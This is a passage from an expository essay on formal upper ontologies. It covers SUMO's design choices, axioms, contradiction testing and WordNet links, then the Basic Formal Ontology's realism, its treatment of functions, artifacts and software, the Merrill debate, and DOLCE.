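Niles and Pease gathered the general ontologies they could find without licence restrictions. These included the library on the server of Ontolingua (Gruber's translation system), the upper levels of ontologies by John Sowa and by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, James Allen's axioms about time, and a formal theory of holes. They first translated everything into one logical language, which was easier than combining the content. Then they merged the two upper levels, which were small and overlapped heavily, and tried to fit every other concept underneath.

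Some sources had the same content in different words. One theory of parts and wholes starts from "part of" and another from "overlaps", but each notion can define the other, so either can be the starting point. Other concepts had no obvious place. Sowa's ontology contained "Mediating Entity", an idea from the philosopher Charles S. Peirce covering anything that brings two other things into a relationship. Niles and Pease accepted that it might be philosophically indispensable, but they removed it because they found it hard to justify in "an engineering-oriented context". They admitted that such judgments were somewhat subjective.

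A harder conflict was over how objects differ from processes. On one view, an object such as a table is completely present at every moment it exists, while a process such as a storm is not. On the other, tables and storms both have earlier and later parts, so they differ only in degree. SUMO follows the first view and makes Object and Process disjoint, so nothing can be both. Niles and Pease chose this view because they wanted to include existing work that assumed substantial objects, along with a published language for specifying processes. Their reason concerns which material to reuse and has no bearing on what tables and storms are.

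Pease and Niles (2002), in *IEEE standard upper ontology*, explain the usual objection to that choice. Suppose Joe loses an arm. If Joe is completely present both before and after, the earlier Joe is identical to the later one. But identical things share all their properties, and only the earlier Joe has the arm. Philosophers have several replies, and Pease and Niles also mention an engineer's reply, that the two views might never lead to a contradiction in any application the standard is meant for. A hospital that records the amputation with its date can work with either view.

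Some members of the project's mailing list proposed avoiding the choice with a lattice of theories, each consistent in itself but incompatible with some of the others, from which users could select. Their opponents replied that several theories would be harder to maintain and use, and that nobody had yet shown that an engineering ontology needed two theories that contradicted each other. SUMO is a single theory, so anyone who adopts it for its treatment of hotels, for example, also accepts its position on Joe.

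### From entity to process

Everything in SUMO is an Entity, either Physical or Abstract. Physical entities have a position in space and time, and Abstract entities are sets and classes, propositions, quantities and attributes. Physical entities divide into Objects and Processes. Objects are either self-connected, with no disconnected parts, or collections, such as a toolkit or a flock of sheep. A collection can gain and lose members and remain the same collection.

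Even in an ontology this general, some choices suit particular users. In the 2001 version, a physical quantity is a number combined with a unit, so 1 metre and 39.37 inches are different quantities, and SUMO needs conversion axioms to show that they are equivalent. Gruber had rejected almost exactly this treatment in 1993, because the two are the same length. It does less harm in SUMO, provided that users take a "quantity" to be a measurement as somebody stated it, which is mostly what people who merge databases have to deal with.

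Organizations caused more trouble. Participants on the mailing list wanted an organization to be able to have rights and obligations, and to exist without members, since a corporation with none can still own assets. Pease and Niles proposed a broad class, OrganisationUnit, that covers both organizations and the positions within them and doesn't require members. But Organisation remained a kind of collection, and every collection in SUMO has at least one member, so a corporation without members can exist in SUMO only as an OrganisationUnit. Pease and Schulz (2022), in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, print part of a proof from a 2009 competition in which a theorem prover derives that a given organization must have a member.

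Niles and Pease found very little existing material on processes to merge, so they started SUMO's process classes from the linguist Beth Levin's classification of more than 3,000 English verbs, which has 48 main classes. They dropped the classes that reflected only grammar or did not seem to refer to real processes, rearranged the others and wrote axioms for them.

### Where people come in

SUMO's axioms are in a language called SUO-KIF. A name that starts with a question mark is a variable, a relation comes before the things it relates, and "=>" means "if … then". A variable that no quantifier introduces stands for everything. One axiom reads:

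```
(=>
  (and
    (instance ?PROC IntentionalProcess)
    (agent ?PROC ?AGENT))
  (exists (?PURP)
    (hasPurposeForAgent ?PROC ?PURP ?AGENT)))
```

In plain English, whoever carries out an intentional process has some purpose for it. If John the carpenter builds a house, a program can conclude that John has a purpose, though not what it is. Pease and Schulz regard having a purpose as an essential part of what makes a process intentional. The 2001 axiom, in the entry for SUMO's *hasPurposeForAgent*, was stronger and also required the agent to be a "CognitiveAgent". That entry describes a purpose as a cognitive attitude and includes a warning that ordinary rules of inference can fail here. Suppose John builds the house to please its first tenant, who happens to be a burglar. A program that freely swaps one description of a person for another would wrongly conclude that John's purpose is to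 please a burglar.

Many purposes, such as a hammer's purpose of driving nails, don't belong to anyone in particular. For these cases SUMO has a simpler relation, *hasPurpose*, which its documentation explains as a goal "with a neutralized agent's intention". But another axiom requires that anything with a purpose has it for some agent, so using *hasPurpose* still commits a program to the existence of an agent, even though the relation doesn't name one. The Basic Formal Ontology, another upper ontology, instead treats a function as an entity that belongs to the thing itself.

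Purpose is also part of how SUMO describes equipment, but there it is mostly in the comments. According to the 2001 entry for SUMO's *Device*, what makes an artifact a device is that it is meant to be used as an instrument for some particular kind of task. The matching axiom mentions neither purposes nor tasks:

```
(=>
  (instance ?DEVICE Device)
  (exists (?PROC)
    (and
      (instance ?PROC Process)
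      (instrument ?PROC ?DEVICE))))
```

This means that every device is the instrument in some process. That is weaker than the comment, since the process could be anything. It is also too strong, since a fire extinguisher that hangs on a wall for ten years and then goes to the scrapyard has a purpose but may never be an instrument in any process. SUMO's entry for *Artifact* has a similar gap between comment and axiom. The comment describes an artifact as the product of an intentional process, but the axiom requires only that it result from a process, so a pebble that a river has worn smooth fits the axiom but not the comment.

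Niles and Pease could have closed this second gap by writing "IntentionalProcess" instead of "Process" in the axiom. As the axioms stand, someone who wanted a vocabulary of equipment with no people in it could keep them and rewrite the comments.

Someone rewrote SUMO's comment for the term "machine". An early definition, in SUMO's *Machine comparison table*, limits machines to self-powered devices whose energy does not come from the exertion of humans or animals, which excludes bicycles. A later version defines a machine as a device that automatically converts a well-defined resource into a well-defined result. This definition no longer mentions people, but the parent class, device, still involves them because a device has a purpose.

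Elsewhere the human viewpoint is easy to overlook. The *Sieve* entry in Sigma KEE, the software people use to browse SUMO, describes a sieve as a device for removing "unwanted" substances from desirable ones. Two builders can use the same sieve in the same way, one to get gravel and the other to get sand, so which substance is unwanted depends only on what each builder wants.

Readers who rely on the English can also miss what an axiom means. Pease (2004), in *Standard Upper Ontology Knowledge Interchange Format*, the manual for SUO-KIF, illustrates the language with the rule that a sleeping person cannot perform an intentional action. But the printed formula uses different variables for the person and the sleeper and never makes them the same, so taken literally, it concerns any person and any sleeping thing. Readers hardly notice, because they have already read the intended meaning in the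 sentence above the formula.

### English words and the mapping to WordNet

English entered SUMO a second time through WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one for each meaning. Pease and Niles reported in 2002 that they had linked about 90% of WordNet's more than 60,000 noun meanings to SUMO, and the links now cover all of WordNet. A link can mark a WordNet meaning as equivalent to a SUMO term, as falling under it, or as an instance of it. The meaning "horse" is equivalent to Horse, for example, while one sense of "education" falls under EducationalProcess.

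The links let people search SUMO by typing ordinary words, and they help programs that process language. Pease and Niles also used them to check that SUMO was complete, adding terms or axioms whenever they found a general WordNet meaning that SUMO did not represent adequately. In effect, whether something belonged in SUMO then depended on whether English has a word for it.

There are far more English meanings than SUMO terms, so most links between them are loose. Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2017), in *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet*, checked a random sample of 75 pairs of meanings. They judged both links correct in 43 pairs, but both were also precise in only 17 of those. The links for adjectives were especially poor, because many adjectives are linked to processes when they should be linked to attributes. "Homemade", for instance, falls under Making, a process,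 although it describes a thing. In earlier tests they had found "whisper" linked to Speaking and "shout" to Vocalizing. WordNet lists the two verbs as opposites, but a prover showed that something can be an instance of both SUMO classes.

### The search for contradictions

If a theory's axioms contradict one another, every statement follows from them, including false ones. Pease and Schulz write that SUMO is much too large for the programs that can prove a theory consistent, so its maintainers look for contradictions instead. Automated theorem provers suit this job because they usually prove a statement by deriving a contradiction from its negation. If a prover derives a contradiction without using the negation, the axioms themselves are inconsistent.

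Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, tested SUMO's 2010 release, which has 55,588 formulas in first-order logic. A prover rarely finds contradictions in a set that large, so they extracted 48,600 smaller sets, each centred on one symbol, and gave the prover three seconds for each. It found contradictions in 653 sets, all involving one faulty axiom that defined the union of two classes with the wrong relation. After removing the axiom, they found no more. This is limited evidence of consistency, because the prover ran out of time on about 85% of the sets.

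A later contradiction took a proof of 120 steps. Pease and Schulz trace it to an axiom in SUMO's weather file that made anything located in an air stream a gas. Other axioms imply that there is an air stream in the Southern Ocean and that every region has something physical in it. The axioms did not rule out that this thing was the United Nations, which is physical in SUMO but cannot be a gas. The repair was to replace "located" with "part", since a bird can be located in the wind without being a gas. Someone who reads "what is in an air stream is gas" takes "in" the right way without thinking, which may be why its author missed the mistake.

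Improved provers still find a few contradictions in SUMO each year. Pease and Schulz don't find this alarming, because they argue that the goal in common-sense reasoning is closer to "utility" than to the guaranteed consistency that a mathematical theory needs, and that a proof remains good if the axioms it uses are sound. The standard of correctness therefore also depends on the intended use. Most of the testing for contradictions has been limited to first-order logic, which cannot directly express what someone believes or intends. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023) gave a formal meaning to some of the axioms that go beyond first-order logic and extended the search for contradictions to part of them.

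### Competency questions for a theory of everything

Consistency doesn't show that an ontology can answer useful questions. The usual test is a list of competency questions supplied by someone with a problem to solve. An upper ontology has no such user, so Javier Álvez, Paqui Lucio and German Rigau, at the University of the Basque Country, had to find another source of questions to test Adimen-SUMO, their first-order version of SUMO's upper and middle levels.

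For *Improving the Competency of First-Order Ontologies* (2015) they assembled 64 questions by hand, such as whether the axioms imply that tables have no brain. One statement that should not follow was "Organisms cannot be dead", but after a round of repairs it did. The prover's proof led them to four axioms:

- Nothing is both dead and living.
- Being dead is a way of being unconscious.
- Being unconscious is a state of consciousness.
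- A sentient thing is living if and only if it has some state of consciousness.

A dead organism would therefore have a state of consciousness, and so be alive. Álvez and his colleagues removed the second axiom. All four axioms had been there before the repairs, but the theory of attributes had been too weak for anything to follow from them. Weak axioms can hide mistakes, which is a drawback of Gruber's advice to choose the weakest sufficient theory.

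For a larger test, they generated questions automatically from WordNet. If WordNet lists two words as opposites, the corresponding SUMO terms should exclude each other, and if it lists a noun as the result of a verb, the corresponding SUMO process should produce such a thing. Of 3,556 statements that should follow, a prover derived 4 from an older first-order translation of SUMO, 89 from the first version of Adimen-SUMO and 894 from the repaired one. The last figure somewhat overstates the ontology's performance, because 673 of the 894 statements were claims that a link to WordNet was wrong. The other 221 were about the world, out of 1,344 such statements tested.

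The 2017 tests had 4,969 questions about the knowledge in the ontology. Between them, five theorem provers answered 1,666 (34%) using an improved Adimen-SUMO. The share answered varied widely by kind of question.

| Subject of the question | Questions | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| opposites | 3,004 | 1,444 | 48% |
| who or what carries out a process | 829 | 43 | 5% |
| what a process uses as an instrument | 348 | 61 | 18% |
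| what a process results in | 788 | 118 | 15% |

The results in the first row are weaker than they look, because most of the successes come from a very easy form of question. The question generated from "stained" and "unstained", for example, is only whether there is some instance of colouring and some other thing that is not a change of surface. In the sample that Álvez and his colleagues checked by hand, 9 of the 17 proofs about opposites depended on an incorrect link to WordNet. When the links were correct and the provers still failed, the ontology usually lacked the necessary knowledge. Nothing in it implied, for instance, that a birth cannot also be a death. *Commonsense Reasoning Using WordNet and SUMO* (2019), a follow-up analysis of a sample of the questions, also found faulty links and missing knowledge.

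The 5% for agents is more informative. SUMO has a relation for who carries out a process, and an axiom that gives the agent of any intentional process a purpose, but it seems to have little about which agents do what. The questions are also open to doubt. Because "instructor" comes from "instruct", one of them requires every educational process to have a teacher as its agent, which may be wrong when someone learns Greek from a book.

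To make such tests possible, Álvez and his colleagues added an axiom that every class in the ontology has at least one instance. Adimen-SUMO leaves out most of SUMO's individuals, so without this axiom a prover would often have nothing to reason about. By Quine's criterion, this single axiom commits the ontology to at least one member of each of some 2,100 classes.

### SUMO today, and the standard

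In July 2001 SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 statements. SUMO's *Knowledge base statistics* (2026) lists 15,784 terms and 218,952 axioms on 21 May 2026, about 300 terms and 5,500 axioms more than in December 2025. (SUMO's home page gives different round figures, 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms, probably because it counts a different selection of files.) Nearly all of the axioms are simple facts, and only 7,575 are rules like the ones quoted above. The statistics class 126 of the rules as epistemic (about knowledge or belief) and 106 as deontic (about obligation or permission). Someone who wanted to remove these two kinds of rules from SUMO could find them by their logical form, but the same search would miss the sieve example.

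SUMO's users' interests are clearest in the files below the upper levels. Pease now works at the US Naval Postgraduate School. In July 2026, SUMO's *Manifest* there, which lists the files in use, included files on military devices, naval modelling, weapons of mass destruction, law, emotions, dining and hotels.

Much of the recent research combines SUMO with language models. Pease's 2025 publications include work on using language models to translate English into formal logic, with theorem provers helping to improve the translations. SUMO's website offers a set of paired English and logical sentences for training such systems. SUMO's long-standing links to English words are an advantage for this use. Another 2025 paper applies SUMO and theorem proving to the navigation rules for ships.

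Niles and Pease wrote SUMO for a standard upper ontology that the IEEE never issued. In 2002 the working group also had a rival proposal, a theory for relating different ontologies to one another, and had not decided whether to choose one or merge the two. A narrower IEEE standard did use SUMO, which the IEEE owns. IEEE 1872, published in 2015, is an ontology for robotics and automation that takes its general categories from SUMO. The standard classes a robot as both a device and an agent, and defines it by the tasks it is meant to accomplish in the physical world.

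Because of that double classification, someone using SUMO can describe a welding robot as either the instrument in a process or the agent of an intentional process. The first description satisfies the axioms for devices. Under the second, the axiom about purposes also applies, which implies that the robot has a purpose of its own.

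## The Basic Formal Ontology and its claim to describe reality

Gruber judged ontologies by their purposes, and the builders of SUMO settled some hard questions by asking what engineers could use. The philosophers behind the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) instead think the terms of a scientific ontology should refer to types of thing that exist in reality, and they leave it to scientists to discover which types those are. Barry Smith, of the University at Buffalo, has led this approach since the early 2000s, and he and Pierre Grenon set out BFO's main categories in 2004. If an ontology can describe what exists, its designers' purposes should have little influence on its content, so BFO is the main challenge to the view that ontologies merely serve purposes.

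BFO is far smaller than SUMO. *Basic Formal Ontology* (Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg, 2021) counts 38 classes in BFO, none of them particular to a field such as physics, medicine or psychology. Experts in each field add their own terms under these classes. *Ontological realism* (Smith and Ceusters, 2010) objects that SUMO contains its own tiny biology, with classes such as "fruit-Or-vegetable" that biologists are unlikely to accept.

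### Which terms refer to types

Smith and his Buffalo colleague Werner Ceusters divide the world into particulars, which exist only once, and types (or "universals"), which can have many instances. One patient's influenza is a particular, and influenza is a type. If current science is right, "electron", "planet" and "death" also refer to types. Electrons, for example, resemble one another because of what they are. "Organism belonging to the King of Spain" picks out real organisms but does not refer to a type, because those organisms share only a relation to one man.

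This test requires more than truth, because many statements about the king's organisms are true, and truth alone gives no reason to leave the term out. Yet *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020), on ontologies for intelligence analysis, says one merit of realism is that anyone can judge an assertion in an ontology by asking whether it is true. Smith and Ceusters admit that they have no simple recipe for identifying types. They leave the choice to the scientists in each field, who over time keep the terms that serve their theories.

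The test excludes many terms that people want for practical reasons. Smith and Ceusters reject "known allergy", "other diabetes" and "pneumonia diagnosed by inspection of sputum sample", because these depend on what somebody knows as well as on what the patient has. A hospital may need such terms, which is one reason a vocabulary built for patient records, such as SNOMED CT, is hard to fit to BFO. Smith and Ceusters would put these terms in an application ontology, built for a specific use, and define them using types from a reference ontology. A reference ontology covers the settled part of one science, and it should include a term only if there is experimental evidence that instances exist. A realist ontology can therefore cover the anatomy of zebrafish but, as Neuhaus points out, not that of unicorns.

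*The Common Core Ontologies* (2024), which describes eleven ontologies that extend BFO, lists two principles besides realism. Fallibilism holds that experts provide the best evidence of what exists but can be wrong. Adequatism holds that developers should represent everything that experts in a field take seriously and resist paraphrasing any of it away. Quine used paraphrase to avoid unwanted ontological commitments, so developers who follow adequatism deliberately accept more commitments.

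### A clay pot in BFO's categories

BFO first separates continuants from occurrents, much as SUMO separates objects from processes. If a potter shapes and fires a clay pot to hold water, the pot is a continuant, while the firing and any period during which the pot holds water are occurrents.

In BFO, a pot is an independent continuant because it does not need a bearer. Its shape is a specifically dependent continuant, an entity in its own right that cannot exist without that pot. Anyone who adopts BFO therefore accepts that the pot's shape, mass and fragility exist, as well as the pot. Quine held that "Some dogs are white" requires white dogs but no whiteness, whereas BFO has an entity for each dog's own colour and a type to which those entities belong.

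Specifically dependent continuants include qualities and realizable entities. A quality, such as the pot's shape, is fully present whenever it exists. A realizable entity, such as the pot's fragility, may exist without ever being realized, since the pot may never break. *Grounding Realizable Entities* (Rabenberg, Benson and colleagues, 2024) sets out BFO's definitions of the two main kinds of realizable entity, dispositions and roles. A disposition exists because of its bearer's physical make-up, so the bearer cannot lose it without changing physically. A role exists because its bearer is in physical, social or institutional circumstances that the bearer need not be in, and losing the role need not change the bearer.

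A function is a disposition whose bearer has the right physical make-up because that make-up arose, by natural selection or intentional design, in order to do something.

| BFO category | Example in the pot | How the pot could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | its round shape | someone crushes it |
| Disposition | its fragility | someone treats the clay to make it tough |
| Function, a kind of disposition | holding water, as the potter intended | it cracks right through |
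| Role | serving as a doorstop | its owner stops wanting a doorstop |

Roles need not involve people. *Dispositions and Roles of Generically Dependent Entities* (Neuhaus, 2025) gives the example of water bamboo, which has the role of food for pandas and would lose it if pandas became extinct. A gazelle's heart can have both a disposition to pump blood and the role of dinner for a carnivore. A chemical can likewise keep its structure whether or not anyone uses it as a herbicide.

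Rabenberg and colleagues found that BFO has no relation connecting a disposition, such as salt's solubility, to the qualities it depends on, such as salt's lattice structure. They propose adding one.

### Functions and makers' intentions

Suppose a flood leaves a lump of clay in exactly the shape of a potter's pot, and the sun bakes it until the two are physically alike. Both can hold water, for the same physical reasons, but only the potter's pot has the function of holding water, because only it got its shape by design. Nobody could discover this difference by examining them. To call the pot's disposition to hold water a function, someone has to know or assume what the potter intended.

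A realist can reply that the potter's intentions are as real as the clay. *The Common Core Ontologies* similarly argues that language, concepts and mental representations exist in reality and so fall within the scope of a realist ontology. This answers the charge that the category of function is a fiction, but the category still isn't neutral about people, because a pot's function depends on what the potter intended. Someone could describe everything the pot can do using only dispositions, without mentioning the potter.

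BFO distinguishes abilities that arose for a purpose from other abilities, probably because of the work its designers wanted it to support. Biologists need to tell a diseased heart from a healthy one, and engineers need to tell a broken pump from a working one. To do so, they must know what the heart or pump is supposed to do as well as what it can do now.

BFO's definition seems to serve this need imperfectly. A pot that cracks right through no longer has the disposition to hold water. Since its function was that disposition, it has apparently lost the function too, although most people would say it still has a function and fails to perform it. Earlier versions of BFO avoided this particular difficulty. Versions up to 1.1.1 made function and disposition mutually exclusive categories (Röhl and Jansen 2014).

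BFO's structure also reflects the interests of its early users. The Gene Ontology, which biologists began in 1999, has three divisions: cellular component, molecular function and biological process. Smith and Ceusters call it an important feature of BFO that its three main categories (independent continuant, dependent continuant and occurrent) echo this design. They recommend that developers aim for consistency with existing reference ontologies in relevant fields, even when making decisions about the upper levels. If accountants had built the first successful reference ontology, the same advice could have led to a different structure.

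### Things that people use for other purposes

BFO treats a user's intentions differently from a maker's. Its developers say that if someone picks up sticks in the woods to use as chopsticks, the sticks gain a role but not a function. Toyoshima, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *The Interconnection Between Artifacts and Realizables Entities*, develop this remark into a theory of artifacts. They call something a canonical artifact if someone intentionally produced it for a purpose, and a "usefact" if someone intends to use it for a purpose it was not made for. A clay pot is a canonical artifact. When its owner decides to prop a door open with it, it becomes a usefact as well, even if the owner never does so. A pebble that someone chooses as a paperweight is only a usefact.

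These terms are difficult to define with BFO's categories. Toyoshima and colleagues call a realizable entity intentional if an intentional act brings it into being for a goal. The pot's disposition to hold water qualifies, and so does the pebble's role as a paperweight, because they count mental selection as an act.

They separate the two cases by asking whether the thing could already do what somebody now wants from it. The pebble could hold down papers before anyone chose it, so whenever it fulfils its new role, it also realizes an older disposition. The clay had no disposition to hold water before the potter shaped it, so its new disposition is "novel". A material canonical artifact is a material thing that bears a novel intentional realizable entity.

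For Toyoshima and colleagues, a usefact must have an intentional realizable entity that isn't novel, and the older disposition that this entity matches must not itself be a novel intentional one. Without the second condition, a water pot would count as a usefact when someone plans to keep water in it, because the plan gives the pot a role that matches a disposition it already has. The condition excludes this case because the potter made the pot to hold water. The pot still counts as a usefact when used as a doorstop, since nobody shaped it to hold doors.

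These definitions depend on when a disposition counts as new. Toyoshima and colleagues imagine someone carving the pebble into a cube. If the old disposition to hold down papers survives the carving, the cube may be a usefact. If the carving replaces it with a new disposition to hold papers tightly, the cube is a canonical artifact. They accept that some such cases have no definite answer. A complete physical description of the pebble before and after the carving would fit either classification.

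An earlier paper by Toyoshima, Barton and Ethier, *Investigating Functions in BFO from the Viewpoint of Extrinsic Dispositions* (2022), analyses functions that come from use in terms of "extrinsic dispositions", which fall outside BFO's category of disposition. BFO can therefore represent a user's purposes, although its category of function was designed around the maker's.

### The dispute over realism

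BFO's method appealed to biologists partly because some existing vocabularies were carelessly built. In June 2010 the US National Cancer Institute's thesaurus classified every entity as a "conceptual entity", which Smith and Ceusters compare to classifying every apple as a green apple. It also listed Alabama, France and "door" under "geographic area". Smith and Ceusters blame such mistakes largely on the widespread doctrine that the terms of an ontology refer to concepts.

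Gary Merrill, a philosopher at North Carolina State University who had also worked on ontology software for the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, agreed with many of their criticisms. In *Applied Ontology* in 2010, he argued that neither the criticisms nor the good advice accompanying them depended on the existence of universals. He held that developers could avoid the same errors by applying principles of logic, semantics and the philosophy of language.

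Smith and Ceusters quote much of Merrill's argument in their reply. Merrill thought scientists need to decide which predicates to use, such as "has the flu" or "is a non-smoker", and to test whether they apply. When a doctor describes the symptoms of flu and the tests for it, he wrote, "the flu universal does not make an appearance".

He also thought that realism could hinder research. Evidence may show that non-smokers are less prone to heart and lung disease than smokers, yet realists deny that there are negative universals such as "non-smoker". Physicists had to formulate hypotheses about the Higgs boson before they knew whether it existed. That year, in *Realism for scientific ontologies*, Michel Dumontier and Robert Hoehndorf similarly argued that BFO's requirement that every class have real instances does not meet the needs of scientists who must communicate their theories unambiguously,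 especially theories about things that are hard to observe.

Smith and Ceusters reply that "non-smoker" in the medical finding means a human being who does not smoke. An ontology can define this using the types *human being* and *act of smoking*, so it can still express the finding. They reject only a universal that covers everything that doesn't smoke, including glasses of water and numbers. For the Higgs boson, they would use a provisional term in an application ontology until experiments settled the question, much as chemists give provisional names to elements that nobody has yet made. These answers seem adequate, since scientists can still state their hypotheses, though in a separate ontology from their established results.

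Smith and Ceusters' answer about flu is weaker. They argue that doctors could not apply the same test to one patient after another unless there were something repeatable that each patient could have. But they also say that a doctor confirms pneumonia by testing sputum for things such as blood, bacteria and antibodies. A doctor who denied that universals exist would run the same tests and get the same results. They can add that blood and bacteria are universals too, but this gives neither doctor anything more to test.

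Their main defence is that realism, as they mean it, is a method and not a metaphysical doctrine. Developers should assume that their terms refer to types, and remove any term that turns out not to. They say that opponents of universals can treat all talk of types as a way of talking about scientists' beliefs or language, and "still gain full practical advantage from our methodology". Some users of the method do reject universals. Here they concede Merrill's central point, because if people who deny that types exist get all the benefits, the benefits cannot depend on types existing.

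Smith and Ceusters establish that developers need shared restrictions, and that Merrill had not supplied any. One of their example sentences, about what the drug simvastatin does in certain animals, contains only a few general terms but indefinitely many predicates, such as "promotes something" and "promotes something in normocholesterolemic animals". Groups that choose freely among predicates will choose differently, and their ontologies will be incompatible. Restricting the choice to general terms that scientists already use makes agreement much easier.

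Proponents of the Basic Formal Ontology compare such standards to traffic laws, which are indispensable even if chosen arbitrarily, as long as they are widely accepted. This argument would support any widely accepted standard, including one that isn't claimed to describe reality. A better reason for preferring theirs, though still one about cooperation, is that scientists already agree on much of science. According to *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units*, supporters of realism argue that accepted theories provide a common foundation, which reduces individual quirks and helps systems work together.

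Merrill (2010) answered them in the same double issue of the journal. He returned to what he considered "fundamental incoherencies" in their realism and proposed an alternative that he thought compatible with many of their goals. In *Ontology, Ontologies, and Science*, Merrill (2011) recommended that philosophers help scientists with particular problems instead of bringing them a complete metaphysical system. Philosophers have produced several such systems, some of them incompatible, and scientists have no obvious way to choose among them. He also warned that attachment to a system could make philosophers dogmatic and coercive.

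One of his examples was an argument in January 2008 about the OBO Foundry, a collection of approved biomedical ontologies that use BFO as their top level. A proposed rule would have admitted at most one ontology for each domain and required any later competitor to merge with it. The participants disagreed about what merging meant and whether it was always possible. They also lacked a clear account of what makes two ontologies overlap or one better than another.

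Smith and Ceusters reply that the Foundry does not restrict what anyone may build, and that it benefits from outside competition. Even so, Merrill's worry is more convincing here than in the argument about universals. A biologist can ignore the metaphysics, but if the Foundry accepts only one ontology of cells, everyone who wants to work within the Foundry has to use that ontology's distinctions.

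### Software without functions

BFO's categories have a gap that seems to come from its designers' focus on material things. Neuhaus begins with the sentence "The software Protege has the function of editing ontologies", which sounds obviously true but cannot be true in BFO 2020, the version that became an international standard. Protégé is an ontology editor, so many of BFO's users know it well.

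BFO classifies software as a generically dependent continuant, which needs a carrier but not any particular one. Datasets, engineering blueprints and the novel *Moby Dick* belong to the same category. The novel survives the loss of any single copy, but according to BFO it would cease to exist if every copy did.

BFO's axiom about what can bear a function is one obstacle to giving functions to generically dependent continuants such as Protégé. In BFO a function inheres in its bearer, and inherence is a form of specific dependence. Roughly, x specifically depends on y if x cannot exist without y and the two share no parts. Protégé's function meets this condition, since it could not exist without Protégé. But BFO also restricts what y can be, which implies that nothing specifically depends on a generically dependent continuant. The same restriction prevents these continuants from having qualities,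 so a poem cannot be ornate, though a sculpture can. Since BFO treats ownership as a quality, it also follows that nobody owns a patent.

The definitions of disposition and role are a further obstacle, because they distinguish the two by whether losing one would change the bearer's physical make-up, and a program has no physical make-up. Neuhaus replies that this criterion already fails elsewhere in BFO. A cave can be liable to collapse, even though BFO regards it as an immaterial space, distinct from the rock around it.

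Smith suggested a repair to Neuhaus in conversation. When people attribute a disposition to a story, they could really be talking about the books, computer chips and other things that carry it. Neuhaus works out how an ontology might define a scary story on this approach:

$$
\text{ScaryStory}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{GDC}(x) \land \forall y\,\bigl(\text{carrier}(y,x) \rightarrow \exists z\,(\text{Scary}(z) \land \text{inheres}(z,y))\bigr)
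$$

Something is a scary story if it is a generically dependent continuant (GDC) and all its carriers have a disposition to scare. This requires no change to BFO and adds no ontological commitments, because users can always replace the new term with its definition.

Neuhaus gives four objections to the view that a story's disposition to frighten belongs to its physical carriers. The term "scary story" would apply to the story, whereas BFO's other terms for dispositions apply to the dispositions themselves, and he expects this to confuse people. Because only the carriers would have dispositions, the ontology could not represent a change in the disposition of a story or a program, such as Microsoft Windows becoming less likely to crash. The carriers have little in common physically, so it is hard to believe that ink, braille and punch cards all have the same physical disposition to frighten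 children. The last problem is ownership, since the Coca-Cola company owns its logo but a customer who buys a bottle owns the paint that carries it.

The approach also seems to work badly for Protégé. A printed copy of its source code is presumably a carrier, but a printout cannot edit an ontology. If every carrier must have this function for the program to have it, a single printout would mean that Protégé lacks it.

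Neuhaus prefers to change BFO so that qualities, dispositions and roles can inhere in generically dependent continuants, and he offers a broader test for distinguishing dispositions from roles. A disposition would be something its bearer can lose only through a change in its own physical qualities, in the physical qualities of the material thing that determines its location, or in its parts and their arrangement. The cave loses its disposition to collapse only if the surrounding rock changes, and "Hansel and Gretel" loses its disposition to scare children only if someone rewrites it. Serving as an example in Neuhaus's paper is a role, because the story could stop doing so without changing.

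The new test suits software fairly well, since changing what a program can do usually means changing its code. It is less convincing for stories, because "Hansel and Gretel" might stop frightening children if they became used to much more frightening things, even though its words had not changed. Neuhaus also does not offer a revised definition of function, although the current one also refers to physical make-up.

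He reports that the literature on BFO gives no reason for the restriction. It plausibly arose because generically dependent continuants were added late, and many of BFO's early users worked on cells, organs and diseases, whose dispositions belong to material things. The restriction causes more trouble for engineers. Under BFO, a modern car's brake pads can have a function, but the software that controls its anti-lock system cannot.

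### DOLCE and common sense

In 2002, an Italian group that included Guarino published another upper ontology, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering (DOLCE). The group openly adopted a human viewpoint. It aimed to capture the categories that underlie human language and common sense, and did not claim that these reflect the deepest structure of the world.

DOLCE distinguishes an object from the matter that constitutes it, so a pot and its clay are two things in the same place. This fits the way people talk, since they would say that the clay is older than the pot. Stefano Borgo and Laure Vieu apply constitution to artifacts, and Toyoshima and colleagues quote their conclusion about a pebble chosen as a paperweight: "The paperweight exists as soon as the agent selects it on the beach". In Toyoshima and colleagues' own account, which uses BFO, the pebble gains a role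 and no new object appears. A role is also an entity in BFO, so on both accounts the agent's selection brings something into existence.

Smith and Ceusters, who favor BFO and so are not neutral about its rival DOLCE, write that the two grew out of a common philosophical orientation. They object mainly to DOLCE's scope, which includes leprechauns and cases of pneumonia in nineteenth-century Russian novels. Covering such things makes DOLCE rely on possible worlds, and they doubt that this helps scientists.

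Smith and Ceusters also point out that BFO, DOLCE and SUMO all separate continuants from occurrents and arrange their classes mostly in hierarchies where each class has one parent. They treat this agreement as support for their view of general terms. It may instead suggest that BFO's top categories owe as much to common sense as to science, though common sense could be right about them. Smith and Ceusters acknowledge that philosophers have disputed the division between continuants and occurrents for some two thousand years. They argue for keeping it because developers need to settle on one choice.

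### BFO as a standard

In 2021 BFO became the first upper ontology to be an international standard under ISO and IEC. *Basic Formal Ontology (BFO)*, BSI's British edition of the standard, describes BFO as a resource for exchanging information among different kinds of information system, which is close to Gruber's original reason for building ontologies. DOLCE became another part of the same standard in 2023, so ISO and IEC have not chosen between BFO's realism and DOLCE's common-sense approach.

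BFO's use has grown quickly. Smith and Ceusters counted about 75 projects in the life sciences in 2010, Otte and his colleagues counted more than 350 projects in all fields in 2021, and Neuhaus reported more than 600 ontologies in 2025. Neuhaus kept his proposed changes to BFO small because its developers tend to avoid radical ones.

In 2024 US defence and intelligence agencies adopted BFO and the Common Core Ontologies as baseline standards for their ontologies. Developers update the Common Core Ontologies to meet stakeholders' needs as well as to correct errors. Under adequatism, these needs can shape an ontology's contents because developers are supposed to represent whatever the experts in a field take seriously. In biology those experts may study cells, while in an intelligence agency they are analysts, who take seriously the people, equipment and events that their agency wants to track.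 Developers in both fields could follow the realist method correctly and still build ontologies with very different contents.

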